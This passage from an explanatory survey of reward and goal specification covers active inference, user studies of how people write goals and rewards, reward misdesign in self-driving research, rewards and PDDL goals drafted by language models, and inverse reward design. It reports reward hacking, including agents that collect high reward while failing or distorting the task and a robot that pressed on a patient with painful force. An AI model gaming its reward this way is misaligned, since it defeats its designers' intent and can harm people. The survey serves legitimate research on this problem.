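The first part is equivalent to a reward. If the designer sets p(o) proportional to e^r(o), then −log p(o) equals −r(o) plus a constant, so minimising its average is the same as maximising the expected reward. Active inference differs in that it also values information gain for its own sake. An active inference agent may give up some reward to learn something it will never use, whereas the game program described earlier gave no value to a search that could not change its move.

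The extra term can change what the agent chooses even in a simple case. Suppose its preferred distribution of observations is 80% coffee and 20% tea. It can use a machine that always makes coffee, one that always makes tea, or one that makes coffee 80% of the time and tea otherwise.

| Machine | E[ −log p(o) ] | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Always tea | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
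| Coffee 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent that used log p(o) as its reward would choose the first machine, while the active inference agent chooses the third, whose drinks match its preferred probabilities exactly. The third machine is equivalent to a mixture of the other two but scores better than both. Independence rules that out, so no ordinary reward for coffee and tea gives the active inference agent's ranking. If the designer raises the preferred probability of coffee to 0.99, both agents choose the first machine.

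As Abel and colleagues note, Danijar Hafner, Friston and others generalised this idea in 2020, describing many kinds of task as minimising the distance to a target distribution. Such a target suits an owner who wants variety, or who wants a robot to divide its time between rooms in fixed shares. For an owner who just wants coffee, a reward is simpler, because the probabilities in a target distribution have to express both how much better coffee is and how often the agent should settle for tea.

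### The form and the meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics to organise these results. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Abel and Ho treat rewards as the form of a goal and the preferences between policies that those rewards produce as its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the meaning, and potential-based shaping changes the numbers much more but preserves the best policies.

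They distinguish whether a language can express a given preference at all, which the theorems address, from how easy a particular form is to work with. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, and Abel and Ho suggest that the field may have chosen its usual rules for adding up rewards largely because they make values easy to compute. Two goals with nearly the same meaning can also differ in usefulness. Someone who wants to save money can aim to eat out less or to cook more at home, and cooking more is easier to plan for because they can start by choosing a dish.

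The form of a goal also matters when a designer combines several. Abel and Ho describe a rat that can reach a large cheese by way of a small one on the left or another on the right. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight up the middle, where it misses both small cheeses. Combining the goals before planning gives a route that collects all three. A designer who wants a robot to serve two purposes should therefore combine the objectives rather than the finished policies.

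Abel and Ho list eleven languages for specifying goals, with the computations each supports and what each can express. They mark average rewards and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards. But Subramani and colleagues prove that Markov rewards can also express some orderings that average rewards cannot, and some that temporal logic cannot. Switching from one language to another may therefore let a designer express new goals but rule out others.

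On this account, a reward's meaning is the preference it gives over behaviours, whatever its designer wanted. For example, a reward for collecting dirt favours a vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping dirt and collecting it again. The theorems establish when a reward with the intended meaning exists, but not whether a person would manage to write it.

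## How well people write goals and rewards

Researchers often assume that goals are easier to write than rewards, because people talk about goals every day and rarely give points to situations. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* (2025) with 15 people without expertise in AI. Each participant watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote both a goal and a reward meant to produce the behaviour shown.

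To write a goal, participants chose from a list of six or seven facts the ones that should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, a score of 50 for "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" gives the robot 50 points if it stops while holding the suitcase. About 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards.

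### Listing facts that are true only in passing

The most common mistake in the goals was to include facts that become true during the task but are false at the end. In the suitcase video, the robot picks up the suitcase, carries it and puts it down. Some participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal, but the robot also had to put the suitcase down, so no plan could satisfy the whole list. This mistake does less harm in a reward table, which can give points both for holding the suitcase and for delivering it.

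Rani and colleagues ran two follow-ups. In one, the videos also showed which facts became false as the robot moved. In the other, participants did only the suitcase task and scored facts alone instead of combinations of facts and actions.

| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos show facts becoming false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
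| Scores for facts only, one task | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Each follow-up produced only 15 goals and 15 rewards, so the difference between 73% and 67% is one answer. The last version changed how people wrote rewards, but its share of correct goals was also far above the original 18%, perhaps because the suitcase task was easier than the other two. The results undermine the assumption that goals are easier to write than rewards, without showing the reverse.

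The researchers had expected people to leave things out. An objective is underspecified if it makes some unintended behaviour optimal as well as the intended one. A reward of zero everywhere is an extreme case because it makes every behaviour optimal. An objective is overspecified if it singles out the intended behaviour but uses more facts (in a goal) or non-zero scores (in a reward) than necessary. In the original study, 36% of the rewards were correct but overspecified and 9% were correct but underspecified. Incomplete goals counted as wrong, while underspecified rewards could count as correct, which gave rewards a slight advantage. Without the underspecified ones, 38% of the rewards were correct, still about twice the figure for goals.

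Participants nonetheless preferred goals to rewards. They took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the effort at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. About 87% found goals easier. Another 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a written objective. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

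The studies used small samples and simple tasks. Every action was deterministic, no robot could get stuck in a loop, and participants could see every relevant fact on the screen. Somebody writing an objective for a household robot would first have to think of the relevant facts without such a display.

### Experts who tune by trial and error

Earlier research suggests that experts struggle with rewards too. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting the reward until they are satisfied.

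Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, work on a small task for an hour. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

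A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added hints about how to behave. The correct policy was optimal under 83% of the final rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant set the reward to −0.05 when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it is neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 per step. Going back and forth between food and water earns about 0.6 per step if they are 3 steps apart but about 0.4 if they are 9 steps apart, so in the larger layout the best policy is never to eat.

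In total, 83% of participants set the reward values by ranking how good it was to be in each situation. Only 30% mentioned that an agent accumulates reward over time, which is what makes endless drinking rewarding.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One reward led to a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

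Tuning a reward with one algorithm makes comparisons with other algorithms unreliable, because it gives that algorithm an advantage. However, the evidence comes from a single small task. The 47% success rate can't be meaningfully compared with the matching rate among lay participants in *Goals vs. Rewards*, because the tasks were too different.

### Rewards published for driving

Faulty rewards also appear in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. It introduces eight checks for faulty rewards, most of which a designer can apply without training an agent.

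One check is whether a reward encourages a way of driving instead of a result. At least 13 of the 19 papers had such rewards, for example for staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these papers in detail, and none of the designers described separating these rewards from the true objective, as potential-based shaping requires.

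Another check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nine papers gave enough information for this comparison, and the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards.

Another check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −50. If p is the chance of arriving safely, driving is worth 10p − 50(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 5/6. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six, or about once every 55 km. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' estimate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where road safety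 standards don't apply.

A designer could object that a realistic penalty for crashing would teach an agent early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the realistic penalty as the true objective, but starting training with a lighter one and raising it as the driving improves. That answers the objection in principle, though they didn't test it. The papers they reviewed date from 2021 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about today's driving systems.

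### Scoring a reward against human judgements

Later work turned such comparisons into a score. In the method of Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a person looks at pairs of runs and says which run in each pair is better. If the reward ranks P pairs the same way and Q pairs the opposite way, with no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

A reward that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. The designer can calculate this score without training an agent. When 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food and water task, seeing the score raised their success rate by 41%.

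In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon landing. Agents landed on target 63% of the time with rewards from the six people who saw the score, and 20% of the time with rewards from the five who didn't. The spread of results implies that one of those five wrote a reward that nearly always worked, while the other four's almost always failed. One more working reward in that group would have roughly halved the gap. People who saw the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so it didn't save much work.

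### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can do much of the reward tuning. In Eureka, a language model reads a description of the task and writes eight reward programs. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the best program and asks the language model to revise it. In one run on a button-pressing task, the best of the first eight programs led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

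That run comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), in which researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compared six such methods on four sets of simulated tasks. Most of the methods did about equally well, and only 4 of the 30 design choices the researchers tested clearly helped.

A high score did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoids. Nine humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not only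 the drafts.

Two raters are very few, but some of the problems aren't matters of opinion. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives failure rates for 20 tasks with robot hands. Of the rewards that Eureka drafted, 21.2% gave the learner no useful signal, and 10.4% let it earn a high reward while failing the task. For another method, URDP, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. A system that trains and tests a policy on every draft can easily discard rewards that give no useful signal, but to discard the other kind it needs a measure of success besides the drafted reward.

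### Planning goals drafted by language models

Language models can also translate a plain request into a PDDL goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 requests from colleagues at their company, more than half of them from people who had never written PDDL. The given planning model could not express 45 of the requests, for example because it lacked a necessary fact, and the right answer to these was to say so. Six language models from 2025 answered between 92% and 96% of all the requests correctly. Each also wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests. These errors are the more dangerous ones, because a planner may find a valid plan for something the user didn't ask for.

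Writing a whole problem file, with the objects and the initial state, has been harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 96% of the PDDL that language models wrote for the Planetarium benchmark had correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a small Llama model. A program could parse 76.3% of the model's files, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those. Training on examples raised the share a planner could solve to 80.1%. Error messages from a planner can help a language model repair a file, but a solvable file may still contain the wrong goal.

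Stronger models have largely overcome this when the description is detailed. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote perfect files for problems with up to 100 blocks when the text stated every fact separately. Language models had more trouble with short descriptions of large problems, such as one that puts all the even-numbered blocks in one stack, but did better when they wrote a program to generate the file. When an older model, Qwen2.5, made mistakes, it left out goals more often than it added them (57% against 21%), whereas the lay participants had mostly added too much.

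All these tests start from text that says what somebody wants, and even a perfect translation leaves out whatever that person forgot to mention.

### Rewards learned from choices and demonstrations

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't describe, so a program can try to learn the reward from their judgements. Somebody compares pairs of runs, and the program looks for a reward that makes those choices likely. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 is

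e^(G₁) / (e^(G₁) + e^(G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Muslimani and colleagues instead trained rewards to maximise a smooth version of their agreement score. This worked as well or better on three standard tasks, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 it captured differences in driving style more clearly.

A learned reward may be accurate for the runs people compared but wrong for the new behaviour that training produces. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward with a low error on its own data can therefore lead to a policy far from the best one. For a similar reason, DeepSeek used its learned preference rewards only briefly.

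Learning from demonstrations, or inverse reinforcement learning, has a different problem, which is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the parcel robot watches its owner take the 8-move detour instead of the 4-move route through the wet square. The owner's penalty for getting wet must be at least 4 moves, but it could be 5 or 500. The owner's choices would differ between those two penalties only if the detour were longer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) lists several studies of how far behaviour can identify a reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that some inverse reinforcement learning methods rely on strong assumptions about human rationality. If the owner takes the detour out of habit, for example, the robot can't infer a penalty for getting wet from that choice.

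### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a group that includes Stuart Russell, propose that a robot treat even a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to e^(βU),

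where U is the true value, in the designer's test environment, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number β measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the parcel robot receives a penalty of 1 for each move, and the true penalty for entering a wet square is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The designer could have written either number and wrote 0. Let β be 1.

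If the designer tested the robot only on a dry map, either penalty for water would have led to the same route, so the designer was equally likely to write 0 whatever the true penalty was. The 0 is therefore no evidence about whether water matters, and the probability that it does stays at 50%.

If the designer tested it on the original map, writing 0 would have sent the robot through the water, at a true cost of 4 if water is harmless and 14 if it isn't. Writing 10 would have sent it on the detour, at a true cost of 8 in either case. A designer who doesn't mind water writes 0 with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸) = 0.982, and one who does mind writes 0 with probability e⁻¹⁴/(e⁻¹⁴ + e⁻⁸) = 0.0025. Seeing that the designer wrote 0 therefore lowers the probability that water matters from 50% to about 0.25%.

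When the robot from the dry map meets its first wet square, the straight route has an expected penalty of 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so the robot takes the detour, although its written reward has no penalty for water. If it had started with only a 30% probability that water is penalized, the expected penalty would be 7 and it would go straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, so that it takes the detour in this case too.

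They tested this in a simulated world where the designer had planned for grass and dirt, but the robot also met lava. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious ones reliably avoided it when they had a separate signal for each type of ground. Avoiding it was much harder when the robot had to rely on a classifier that covered only the familiar types. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss unfamiliar things that would have been good.

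The main objection is that the robot's conclusions depend on its assumptions about the designer. If its list of possible rewards leaves out the true one, as it would if the owner cared about noise, the robot can't find the true reward however much evidence it gets. The robot also needs a realistic account of how people make mistakes. If a designer tested on the wet map but never checked the parcels, the robot would still be 99.75% sure that water is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

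In Booth and colleagues' experiment, many experts wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones, which supports the method in one respect. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easiest layout, and many designers made the same mistake of ignoring how rewards add up. The formula treats errors as random, so it would not correctly account for a mistake that most designers share.

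Recent papers such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still assume that a written reward only approximates an unknown true one. A robot that is unsure what its designer wants could also ask, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that looks for test environments likely to expose a flaw in the reward, so that the designer can correct it before the robot is in use. In one case, the program chose a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but made the simulated self-driving car crash. The program found good rewards faster than random testing, though the designers in this experiment were simulated too.
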